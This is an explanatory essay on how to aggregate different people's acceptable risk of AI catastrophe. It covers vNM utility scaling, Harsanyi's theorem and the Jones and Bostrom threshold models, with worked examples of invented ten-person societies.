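# Comparing and scaling people's preferences when adding up how much AI catastrophe risk a society should accept

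## From one person's acceptable risk to society's

Advanced AI could make people far richer and cure much of what now kills them. Many researchers think it could also kill everyone. People differ in how much of that risk they would take for those benefits, but a society has to make one decision for everyone, because such a catastrophe would also kill the people who had opposed taking the risk. Preference aggregation, a field within economics and philosophy, studies how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into a single ranking. One of its oldest methods, utilitarian aggregation, represents each person's preferences with numbers called utilities and adds them up across people.

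Adding up people's preferences requires a common unit, and preferences don't come with one. A society of ten invented people, whose own choices stay the same throughout, can end up launching advanced AI at any risk of catastrophe up to 3% or at any risk up to 77%, depending only on the unit chosen to express each person's utilities.

Economic models of the trade-off tend to avoid this problem by using one utility function for everybody. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses this approach to weigh faster growth against a one-time chance of extinction, and remarks that poor people would be more willing to gamble than people who are rich or very averse to risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate, and adds that it is unclear how such differences would aggregate across the population.

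### One person's threshold

Von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person always picks the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Such numbers exist for anyone who ranks all gambles consistently, as long as tiny changes in probability don't make the ranking jump and mixing the same third prospect into two gambles in equal proportion doesn't reverse the choice between them.

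The AI decision can be reduced to three outcomes: catastrophe (D), in which everyone dies; a pause (P), in which nobody launches advanced AI; and success (S), in which somebody launches it and it goes well. Suppose Ann ranks success above the pause and the pause above catastrophe. She would accept a launch with a very small risk of catastrophe, but at some higher risk, say 30%, she would be indifferent between launching and pausing. If we assign 0 to catastrophe and 10 to success, we must assign 7 to the pause, because a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 0 average 7.

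Of Ann's three numbers, 0, 7 and 10, only the 7 followed from her choices. Any positive affine transformation of her utility function U, which Denti (2015) defines in *Expected Utility* as V = αU + β with α greater than zero, predicts exactly the same choices. The economist David Friedman, in a comment at Econlib (2015), compared this with temperature, where Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same weather with different zeros and different-sized degrees. The Fahrenheit conversion (multiply by 1.8, add 32) changes Ann's numbers to 32, 44.6 and 50, and she still becomes indifferent at 30%.

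A general formula for that point takes two lines. Launching at risk x gives person i an expected utility of x·u_i(D) + (1 − x)·u_i(S), so i prefers the launch to the pause as long as

x·u_i(D) + (1 − x)·u_i(S) > u_i(P).

Collect the terms in x and divide by u_i(S) − u_i(D), which is positive for anyone who ranks success above catastrophe. The inequality holds for every x below

x_i = (u_i(S) − u_i(P)) / (u_i(S) − u_i(D)).

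This x_i is the person's acceptable risk, or threshold. The numerator is how much better success would be than life under a pause, and the denominator is how much better success would be than catastrophe. Ann's threshold is (10 − 7)/(10 − 0), or 30%. The added constant β drops out of both differences and the multiplier α cancels between them, so her threshold stays the same under any change of unit.

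Rescaling a person's utilities leaves their choices unchanged but can reverse comparisons between people. Suppose Bob's utilities are 0 for catastrophe, 98 for the pause and 100 for success, so that his threshold is 2%. Moving from the pause to success then gives Ann 3 and Bob 2. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten raises his gain to 20, although his choices stay the same. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that nothing in two people's utility functions gives meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. Narens and Luce (1983) report that many economic theorists have gone further and held that such comparisons are impossible. That seems too strong as a description of ordinary life, in which people compare each other's gains and losses all the time, though the vNM utilities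 do not contain whatever they rely on to do so.

### From a sum to a weighted average

A vote would avoid this difficulty, since it depends only on which option each person prefers. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, retell an example by Pearce that shows the problem with voting. Four of five kindergarten children prefer an option that gives each of them 1,001 toys to one that gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only the second option cures. The majority chooses the extra toy. Anyone who thinks this result is wrong wants the size of a gain or loss to count, as it does in a sum of utilities.

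There is also a formal argument for adding up individuals' utilities. John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) concedes that the naive view of welfare as a total of measurable satisfactions had not survived criticism, but it reaches a sum by another route. Harsanyi's theorem, in the version stated in Karni and Weymark's *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024), assumes that every individual and society itself choose among gambles in the vNM way, and that society never overrides a unanimous preference. Society must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of the individuals' vNM utilities. Mongin's *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994) notes that Sen and others have disputed that this amounts to an argument for utilitarianism. A more important problem for the AI decision is that the theorem does not identify the weights,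 which Peitler and Schlag try to determine with further axioms.

What the weights do becomes plain once the sum meets the three outcomes. A society that simply adds its members' utilities favours launching at risk x when

Σ [x·u_i(D) + (1 − x)·u_i(S)] > Σ u_i(P),

which rearranges to

Σ [u_i(S) − u_i(P)] > x · Σ [u_i(S) − u_i(D)].

Write w_i for u_i(S) − u_i(D), the gap between success and catastrophe in person i's utility. By the threshold formula, u_i(S) − u_i(P) is the same thing as w_i·x_i. The sum therefore favours launching at every risk below

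x* = Σ w_i·x_i / Σ w_i.

So the social threshold x* is an average of the individual thresholds, weighted by w_i. The individual thresholds come from people's choices and don't depend on the unit, but the weights do.

Ann and Bob's joint threshold depends heavily on how their utilities are scaled. With the numbers above, Ann's weight is 10 and Bob's is 100, so the threshold is (10 × 30% + 100 × 2%)/110, or about 4.5%. Dividing Bob's utilities by ten makes his weight 10 as well and raises the threshold to 16%. Leaving his utilities alone but counting him a tenth as much gives the same result. A normalization, a rule for putting different people's utilities on one scale, is therefore a choice of weights, whether or not the person applying it thinks of it that way. Karni and Weymark describe the ratio of two people's weights as a rate of conversion between utility differences for one and utility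 differences for the other. They add that this rate depends on which representation of each person's utility one starts from, so choosing a representation needs its own argument.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that everyone agrees on x, the risk of catastrophe, but in reality people disagree. Suppose that Carl would accept a risk of up to 97%, and that Bob thinks the actual risk is 1% while Carl thinks it is 90%. Both want to launch, because each thinks the risk is below the most he would accept. A planner who averages their estimates gets 45.5%. If Bob's weight is ten times Carl's, their joint threshold is about 10.6%, so the planner refuses a launch that both of them wanted. The problem is general. Peitler and Schlag cite results by Mongin from 1995 and 1998 showing that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, society's preferences cannot both respect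 unanimity and take the expected-utility form. Assuming shared probabilities avoids this problem, so that the question of scale can be studied alone.

Everyone also survives or dies together, so Carl cannot take his gamble while Bob sits it out. A person's threshold must therefore describe the risk they would accept when everyone's life is at stake, which may differ from the risk they would accept in their own surgery. Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, because an individual faces a 10% chance of dying either way, but he grants that many people instinctively see the two as different. *The Economics of p(doom)* offers a reason for this instinct, which is that births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If that is right, thresholds inferred from the risks people take with their own lives will probably be too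 high.

Finally, catastrophe has to be everyone's worst outcome. Someone who would rather see everyone dead than live under a pause has a threshold above 100%. If a person ranks catastrophe above success, their weight is negative and x* is no longer an ordinary weighted average.

Many people surely prefer the pause even to success, for instance because they would find a world run largely by machines a worse place to live however well it worked. Suppose Dora gives catastrophe 0, success 8 and the pause 10. Her threshold is (8 − 10)/8, or −25%. No probability can be negative, so this threshold means that she would refuse even a perfectly safe launch. Its size is her loss from a safe launch, 2, divided by the gap she sees between success and catastrophe, 8. Her weight is still positive, so she enters the average like anyone else and pulls it down. If the average falls below zero, the pause has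 a higher total score than launching at every level of risk.

### A society of ten

In an invented society of ten, six people are cautious, including Bob, and have a threshold of 2%. Three are moderate, including Ann, with a threshold of 30%, and Carl, the one bold person, has a threshold of 97%. The 2% is rounded from Jones's result for strongly risk-averse people to whom AI offers only faster growth, and the 30% is close to his results for an AI that also halves mortality. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gets 97% by comparing 40 remaining years of life with 1,400. All ten people agree on the probabilities and rank catastrophe as the worst outcome.

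If each person starts with a utility gap of 1 between catastrophe and success, multiplying one group's utilities by ten moves the social threshold as follows.

| Whose utilities grow tenfold | Social threshold x* |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 19.9% |
| The six cautious people's | 4.8% |
| The three moderate people's | 27.3% |
| The bold person's | 56.4% |

Nobody in this society would make a single choice differently from one row to the next.

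A majority vote would block any launch with a risk above 2%, because the cautious people hold six of the ten votes. Leaving the decision to Carl sets the limit at 97%, which is what the formula gives when everyone else's weight is zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that the real decision will probably be closer to leaving it to Carl, because it would be made by a few political leaders or heads of AI companies whose careers and public appearances suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk.

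Harsanyi's theorem narrows the choice of a social threshold very little here. All ten people accept the launch if the risk is below 2% and refuse it if the risk is above 97%, so unanimity settles those cases. Any risk level strictly in between is the social threshold under some set of positive weights. A planner can therefore satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions and still defend 3% or 77%. Scaling preferences so that everyone's gain from AI counts equally gives 3%, scaling them so that everyone's present life counts equally gives 77%, and giving everyone the same range from worst outcome to best gives the 19.9% in the table.

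To turn ten people's choices into one number, a planner has to start with each person's risk threshold and the models that produce it, then ask whether choices among gambles reveal how strongly people want things or only how they feel about risk. The planner then needs a common unit and a set of outcomes to define it. People who would accept almost any risk for a radically longer life need separate treatment, and the rules that let terminally ill patients take unproven drugs are a partial precedent. The planner must also decide whether to count people's wishes about other people's lives and whether to give priority to the worse off. An alternative to adding preferences is to bargain over the pace of AI, with a pause as the default. With either method, the planner finally has to check the result for unintended weights.

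## How models derive the risk a person would accept

Few people could say at what risk of extinction they would stop wanting advanced AI. Models that produce such a number build it from things people have more practice in weighing, mainly income and years of life. The work gets easier if catastrophe has a utility of 0, which costs nothing because the zero of a vNM scale is arbitrary. The threshold formula then shrinks to

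x_i = 1 − u_i(P) / u_i(S),

and a model only has to supply how many times better success would be than life under a pause. Someone for whom success is 2% better has a threshold of about 2%. If success is twice as good the threshold is 50%, and a threshold of 97% requires success to be about 33 times as good.

### How much more wealth is worth

In the 2023 working paper by Jones, consumption per person (what people have to spend on goods and services) grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it. The price is a one-time chance that everybody dies at the launch. How good the faster growth is depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion, in which a single number, γ (gamma), settles this. At γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to them. At γ =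 2 it cuts that value to a quarter, and at γ = 3 to an eighth. The utility of a year with consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

or ū + log c when γ is exactly 1. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows, so utility climbs towards ū and never passes it. Economists call such a function bounded.

The constant ū sets the value of being alive relative to having more to spend. Jones derives it from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. For a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, that value is around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If today's average consumption counts as 1, the utility of a year at that level must then be 6. With γ = 2, this makes ū equal to 7, because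 7 − 1 = 6. Since ū is the upper limit on a year's utility however much a person consumes, the average American already has six sevenths of the maximum. With γ = 3, ū is 6.5 and the share is 92%.

These ceilings keep the threshold low however fast the economy grows. Suppose γ is 2 and AI delivers infinite consumption on its first day. Success would be worth 7/6 as much as keeping today's standard of living forever, so the threshold would be 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Jones's figure is half that, 7.1%, because growth of 2% a year would bring half of the gain even without AI.

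For growth of 10%, Jones adds up the utility of every future year. Later years count for less because the person may have died by then (a 1% chance each year) and because Jones discounts the future by another 1% a year. With γ = 2, the total is 325 under a pause and 341.7 with success, so the threshold is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The same calculation gives the working paper's other thresholds.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
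|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The values in the top row are so much higher because the ceiling is very high near γ = 1. At γ = 1 or below there is no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a blog post that varies the model, puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a threshold of about 10% when AI brings only growth.

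The risk a person would accept depends on income as well as γ. Jones remarks that poor people would gamble more, which follows from the shape of the curve because they are further below the ceiling. If everyone has a γ of 2 and the same ū, the formula gives a threshold of 10% for a person who consumes half as much as the average American, and 2.4% for a person who consumes twice the average.

Jones also has a simpler model, in which AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction for every year it runs, and a planner chooses when to stop. In the model's best-known result, a planner with log utility (γ = 1) runs the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached one in three. That one-in-three chance depends on how much risk comes with each year of growth, so it isn't a general threshold for acceptable risk. If the annual risk is 2%,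 the same planner never switches the AI on. The simple model also leaves out any growth without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, adds 2% growth for the years when AI is off. In the case where this matters most, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

### Why longer life counts for so much more

In Jones's model, halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. It also raises the risk a person would accept from 4.9% to 29.0% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. Jones attributes this to lower mortality being "in the same units" as existential risk. A catastrophe takes away years of life, a cure for cancer adds them, and a year gained is worth about as much as a year lost. Extra consumption, by contrast, has to be converted into utility, and when utility is bounded,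 each additional unit of consumption adds less.

Jones gives an example that doesn't need the conversion. The same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed number of years, every year of life has the same utility, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of life then doubles total welfare, so it is worth a risk of up to 50%. The utility of a year cancels out of the calculation, so this limit doesn't depend on γ.

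In the full model, discounting lowers the acceptable risk below 50%, but γ still has little effect. If growth stays at 2% and AI only halves mortality, Jones's formula gives 25.8% for γ = 2 and 25.4% for γ = 3. Raising growth fivefold adds only one to three percentage points. So unless a person's γ is close to 1, their threshold depends more on what AI does for medicine than on what it does for the economy.

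The published version of *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. According to Houlden, its richer model lets individuals discount their own future at one rate while the planner discounts future generations at another. The main message doesn't seem to have changed. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Jones is a senior fellow, quotes him in 2024 as saying that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise interprets the 2024 paper as favouring AI only if utility is nearly logarithmic or people expect to live much longer.

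### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest model in Bostrom's 2026 working paper, which he calls go/no-go, leaves consumption out and counts years. The choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. One divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400 years. A launch with risk x therefore raises life expectancy as long as

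(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general formula allows for the quality of life as well as its length:

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁) / (q₁·m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual risks of dying without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year in each case. When the annual risk of dying is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so m₁/m₀ equals 40/1,400. The longer life expectancy alone puts the threshold at 97.1%, so better quality can raise it only slightly. Making each year after launch twice as good raises it to 98.6%, and making each year ten times as good raises it to 99.7%.

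If AI adds only 20 years, so that the comparison is between 40 years and 60, the threshold is 33%. Doubling the quality of life raises it to 67%, and a tenfold improvement raises it to 93%. Bostrom's assumptions about quality of life differ sharply from Jones's here, because at γ = 2 no amount of consumption can make a year more than one sixth better than an average American's year today. A tenfold improvement would have to come from something else, such as better health or abilities that people don't have now.

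Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves those of future generations for other work. He notes in a footnote that x could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at the launch, so his model, like Jones's, gives a 97% chance of extinction the same score as the certain death of 97% of people. Life expectancy breaks even at a 97% risk under his assumptions, but he doesn't recommend that anyone accept that risk, and he concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy prescription.

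The 97% threshold comes from comparing launching with never launching, so a person with that threshold may still prefer to wait when the risk is lower. In another of Bostrom's models, safety research reduces the risk over time. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best course for the average person is to wait 9.4 years, even though 50% is far below 97%. Jones also cautions that delay may be best for as long as it lowers the risk.

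### Where the spread comes from

Much of the gap between a threshold of 1.9% and one of 97% comes from what Jones and Bostrom assume AI would do, rather than from differences in people's temperaments. Putting Bostrom's lifespans into Jones's formula, with γ = 2 and 10% growth, raises the threshold from 29% to 72%. Dropping the 1% discounting as well raises it to 97%. With the same γ, the threshold was 4.9% when AI brought only growth.

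This complicates the example of the society of ten, whose members would all get the same outcome if AI goes well. If that outcome includes halved mortality, a high γ can't explain Bob's 2% threshold, because with Jones's other numbers no value of γ brings the threshold below 25%. Bob must either put very little value on the added years or dislike something about a world with advanced AI that neither consumption nor lifespan captures. People could easily have such dislikes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which still cites Jones's 2024 paper for the trade-off between growth and existential risk, argues that consumption, aggregate utility and survival leave much of what makes a life good unspecified.

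A model has to work out each person's threshold from their own γ before averaging the thresholds, and the average needs weights. Giving everybody the same γ is a common mistake. Suppose half of a population has a γ of 1.01, half has a γ of 3, and AI brings only 10% growth. Their average γ is about 2, which gives a threshold of 4.9%. But their actual thresholds are 35% and 1.9%, which average about 18%, and nobody's own threshold is close to 4.9%.

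It is also easy to mix thresholds based on self-interest with thresholds based on concern for everyone. Bostrom's 97% reflects only self-interest, and he warns that people's stated preferences may differ from it for many reasons. An old man may want a slower launch for the sake of a grandchild, and someone who stands to gain glory or profit may want a faster one. Jones's cutoffs are for a planner who also counts people not yet born, since the 1% discount rate is what remains after an allowance for births. They apply to one person only if the 1% is read as that person's own impatience.

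Concern for others often lowers the acceptable risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles. Self-interest can still justify spending to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

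Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the cutoff. When Jones does this, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change mortality, because more is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because later generations would live longer too. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* shows that the cutoff also depends heavily on how a planner values additional people. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, a planner who counts every additional person fully would accept a 52% risk, while one who values each additional person less as the population grows would accept 8%.

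## Separating attitude to risk from strength of preference

Jones's γ sets both how quickly extra consumption loses its value and how reluctant a person is to gamble with consumption. Every vNM utility mixes the two because it is derived from choices among gambles. Someone may refuse a risky AI launch because success would add little to their life or because they dislike risk, and the refusal looks the same either way. A planner needs to know which reason applies when adding up different people's utilities, though not when predicting one person's choices.

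### The same gains with different weights

Suppose Eva and Finn would each have a welfare of 0 in a catastrophe, 1 under a pause and 2 after a success. Welfare here means how good an outcome is for the person, and going from 0 to 1 is as large an improvement as going from 1 to 2. Eva judges gambles by their expected welfare, so her threshold is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or 50%. Finn takes the square root of each welfare level before averaging. His vNM utilities are therefore 0, 1 and 1.41, and his threshold is 0.41/1.41, or 29%.

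A planner who adds up welfare would launch at any risk below 50%, however cautious Finn is. If everyone in the society were like Finn, this planner would launch at a risk of 40% even though every member would refuse.

If the planner adds up vNM utilities instead, Eva's weight is 2, Finn's is 1.41 and their joint threshold is 41%. Finn's caution now counts, but he has less influence than Eva, although they have the same amounts to gain and lose. His attitude to gambles also puts him at a disadvantage in decisions that involve no risk. If the planner could move just one of them from a pause to a success with certainty, the sum would rise by 1 for Eva and by 0.41 for Finn, so Eva would get the benefit.

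Rescaling Finn's utilities doesn't solve this. Multiplying them by 2.41 makes his step from the pause to success equal to Eva's, but his step from catastrophe to the pause then counts 2.41 times as much as hers.

### The dispute between Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark

Harsanyi would have objected to how this example is set up. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) argues that differences in vNM utility have a direct meaning in behaviour. On this view, Finn's preference for a pause over a coin toss between success and catastrophe shows that the step from catastrophe to the pause is bigger for him than the step from the pause to success. The example instead describes the two steps as equal and Finn as averse to risk. Both descriptions predict the same choices. Harsanyi reports that Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls had objected that vNM utilities merely express attitudes towards gambling,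 which have no moral significance.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a related objection in the 1970s, and Weymark later formalized it. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) distinguish the two versions. Sen argued that classical utilitarians wanted to add up welfare, and Harsanyi never showed that vNM utilities measure welfare. Weymark's objection is that the vNM form is only a convenient way to write a ranking of gambles, since any increasing transformation of a person's expected utility gives the same ranking.

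Such a transformation can change a sum of utilities even when it leaves Finn's own threshold unchanged. His expected utility from a launch is 1.41·(1 − x), against 1 for the pause. Squaring both gives 2·(1 − x)² and 1, and his threshold is still 29%. But if the planner adds these squared values to Eva's expected welfare, the joint threshold falls from 41% to 38%. The planner's ranking of gambles also no longer has the expected-utility form that Harsanyi's theorem requires. Economists still disagree on the vocabulary. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, call vNM preferences ordinal to stress that the utilities capture only an order over gambles.

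Harsanyi thought Sen's position was merely verbal. In a passage Greaves quotes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, he says that if a planner ranks policies by a weighted sum of vNM utilities anyway, refusing to call those utilities welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right to be unmoved by it. She compares welfare to the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. If "well-being" was just as indeterminate before decision theory, Harsanyi was free to make it precise using gambles. The claim that Finn's two steps are equal would then have no definite meaning until somebody explained how to measure them.

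That argument does not seem to justify using vNM utilities for every purpose. If several precise meanings are available, a planner still has to choose one, and a planner distributing guaranteed benefits has little reason to choose the one based on gambles.

Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a more formal answer to Sen. They start with a planner who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, as Bentham did. They suppose that this ranking can be extended to gambles so that it has the expected-utility form and respects unanimity, and they prove that the welfare numbers must then be vNM utilities.

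In a society of two Finns, for example, the planner could respect their caution by taking the square root of total welfare, which works as long as both always fare equally well. But suppose one outcome gives one of them a welfare of 4 and the other 0, while another outcome gives each of them 1. Total welfare is higher in the unequal outcome, by 4 to 2, but the sum of their vNM utilities is 2 in both. Unequal weights don't help, because they would favour the unequal outcome only when the person with the greater weight got the 4. So the planner has to give up either total welfare or one of Harsanyi's conditions.

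The proof relies on outcomes in which people fare differently, and a choice between catastrophe, pause and success has no such outcomes if everyone gains or loses together. It also relies on the extension to gambles, which a critic can reject. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, draws the opposite lesson from a similar result. The paper combines Harsanyi's theorem with a theorem by Harvey about utilities that measure the strength of an improvement directly, without gambles. If both theorems hold, the two kinds of utility must coincide. Hosoya finds this so surprising that he concludes one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

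Karni and Weymark treat the claim that vNM utilities measure strength of preference as an openly normative judgement. They don't try to prove it, and they accept that there are other ways to measure strength of preference. This is probably the best course for a planner who has to produce a number, because other people can then see the judgement and reject it.

### One risk-tolerant person among nine cautious ones

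Even if Harsanyi is completely right, his argument doesn't settle how much weight to give each person's utility, as Greaves accepts. An analyst who uses Jones's utility function for people with different values of γ has to choose these weights, and can easily do so without noticing.

The choice is easier to see in a static version of the function, which leaves out growth, mortality and discounting and treats success as unlimited consumption. Everyone gets a utility of 6 from life today and 0 from catastrophe, and an extra dollar today adds the same amount to everyone's utility. Unlimited consumption then adds 1/(γ − 1) to a person's utility, which is 100 for someone with a γ of 1.01 and 0.5 for someone with a γ of 3.

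Now take a new invented society of ten, in which Greta has a γ of 1.01 and the other nine have a γ of 3. Greta's threshold is 100/106, or 94%, and the others' is 0.5/6.5, or about 8%. The weights are 106 for Greta and 6.5 for each of the others. The social threshold is therefore

x* = (100 + 9 × 0.5) / (106 + 9 × 6.5) ≈ 64%.

Greta counts for about 16 times as much as anyone else. Under range normalization, which gives all ten people the same weight, the threshold is 16%. Small changes in Greta's γ also make a very large difference on the dollar scale, as the next table shows.

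| Greta's γ | Greta's threshold | Social threshold, equal value of a dollar today | Social threshold, range normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 63% | 19% | 13% |
| 1.01 | 94% | 64% | 16% |
| 1.001 | 99% | 94% | 17% |

No survey or experiment could plausibly measure a person's γ to the third decimal place. Even from an exact value, we could not tell whether Greta really would gain 200 times as much from unlimited consumption as her neighbours or simply minds gambling less than they do, because her γ is the same in both cases. A utilitarian has a reason to count that gain in full only in the first case.

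### Fair utilitarianism

One proposed fix changes the point at which a dollar counts equally for everyone. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, set each person's marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, to the same number at the poverty line. Their transfer principle is that moving money from anyone above the line to anyone below it must never make society worse off. Suppose Eva's marginal utility at the line were higher than Finn's. Taking a dollar from Eva just above the line and giving it to Finn just below it would then lower the total. The principle therefore requires everyone's marginal utility at the line to be equal. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that, if nobody enjoys risk, this is the only scale that satisfies both the transfer principle and unanimity. A stronger principle, favouring transfers from richer to poorer people at any income level, conflicts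 with unanimity whenever people's attitudes to risk differ.

On this scale, people who are more averse to risk get more priority below the poverty line and less above it. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this reasonable because they see risk aversion as a burden that makes bad luck worse and good luck less valuable. They also show that when a planner divides up income, the division that 0-to-1 scales rank as best gives almost everything to one person for some combinations of preferences. Under their own scale, the best division never leaves one person above the poverty line and another below it.

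For Greta's society, however, fair utilitarianism makes the problem worse, since AI's gains all lie above the poverty line. Fleurbaey and Zuber's model doesn't include early deaths, so the calculation has to assume that each person keeps their own trade-off between consumption and survival. With the poverty line at today's average consumption, the scale is unchanged and the threshold stays at 64%. The threshold rises to 84% with the line at half the average, and to 91% with it at a quarter. To the cautious people, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much at half the average as at the average, but to Greta it is worth only about twice as much. Making a dollar at the half-average line count equally for everyone therefore shrinks the cautious people's utilities to about a quarter of their former size relative to hers.

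### Letting everyone judge the same lottery

Economists often measure how bad inequality is by treating a society's incomes as a lottery over who one might turn out to be. Eden (2020), in *Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, points out that when people's attitudes to risk differ, it is unclear whose attitude should determine the lottery's value. She proposes using people's certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they consider as good as the lottery, as the prizes of a new lottery. Their certainty equivalents for the new lottery become the prizes of the next one, and so on. Society's valuation is the limit of this process.

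Eden applies this procedure to inequality, but it can be extended to a launch. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, each cautious person values the launch the same as a guaranteed 0.88 times today's consumption, while Greta's equivalent is astronomically large. All ten people then value a lottery with an equal chance of each of these ten amounts. The cautious people value it at 0.92 times today's consumption and Greta at about 10,000 times. Repeating the step with these new amounts gives 0.97 and 2.3, and the values soon settle at about 1.02. This is slightly better than today, so society accepts the launch, and its risk threshold under this method is about 10%.

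Greta has far less influence here because the other people treat her enormous equivalent as a one-in-ten chance of being very rich, and they place little value on being very rich. The method replaces a sum of utilities with a process that applies each person's attitude to risk to everyone's prospects. It doesn't establish how much Greta would gain, so a planner would need to want that process for its own sake.

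### Modelling attitude to risk on its own

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), gives each person two functions instead of one. A utility function describes how good outcomes are for the person, and a separate risk function r describes how much weight the person gives to a chance of doing better. A launch at risk x is then worth

u(D) + r(1 − x) · [u(S) − u(D)].

If Finn's utilities are equal to his welfare (0, 1 and 2) and his risk function is r(p) = p², he values a 50% chance of a gain at only 25% of that gain. His threshold is the x at which 2·(1 − x)² equals 1, which is again 29%. Because the square root and the risk function give the same threshold, it can't show which of them describes him. His choices between other gambles can show this, because people with a curved risk function break the rule that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles never reverses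 a choice. Harsanyi's theorem assumes this rule, so it doesn't apply to them.

Suppose that success would raise the welfare of all ten people in Greta's society from 6 to 7, and that they differ only in their risk functions. A planner who ignores those functions and adds up expected welfare gets a threshold of 14%. If the planner instead adds up each person's risk-weighted value of the launch, the threshold is about 9%, assuming the risk functions are powers of p that match the thresholds of 94% and 8%. Both figures are far below 64% because Greta's willingness to take risks no longer increases her weight.

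They depend entirely on the assumption of equal gains, which is consistent with Buchak's theory but doesn't follow from it. The assumption also implies that Greta would accept a 94% chance of death for a life one sixth better than today's, which would be very strange. This suggests that someone with her threshold probably does expect to gain more than her neighbours, though perhaps not 200 times as much.

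### How an analyst can notice the problem

The simplest test is to change one person's γ while leaving everyone else's alone, as in the table for Greta. If the social threshold moves by much more than that person's equal share of the change in their own threshold, γ is also changing their weight. Greta's threshold rises by 32 percentage points when her γ falls from 1.1 to 1.01. Her equal share of that rise is one tenth, or about 3 points, but the social threshold rises by 44.

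Most of Greta's gain of 100 comes from consumption more than a million times today's level, where nobody has ever made a choice that could reveal a γ. Even a thousandfold increase is worth only 6.7 to her. Doubling consumption is worth 0.69 to her and 0.38 to one of the others, so the two are not very different for changes within ordinary experience.

A better remedy would be to measure welfare separately from gambles. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this with 300 people in the UK. Participants rated the life satisfaction of five fictional people from 0 to 10 and chose between gambles whose prizes were those same lives. For a majority, a drop on their own rating scale counted for more than a rise of the same size, so they resemble Finn more than Eva.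 Cooper and colleagues note that this pattern could arise partly because people give too much weight to small probabilities. Alternatively, a point near the bottom of the scale may stand for a bigger change in welfare than a point near the top, in which case Harsanyi's reading would fit these people as well as a dislike of risk does.

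## Choosing a common unit: equal lives, equal gains or equal ranges

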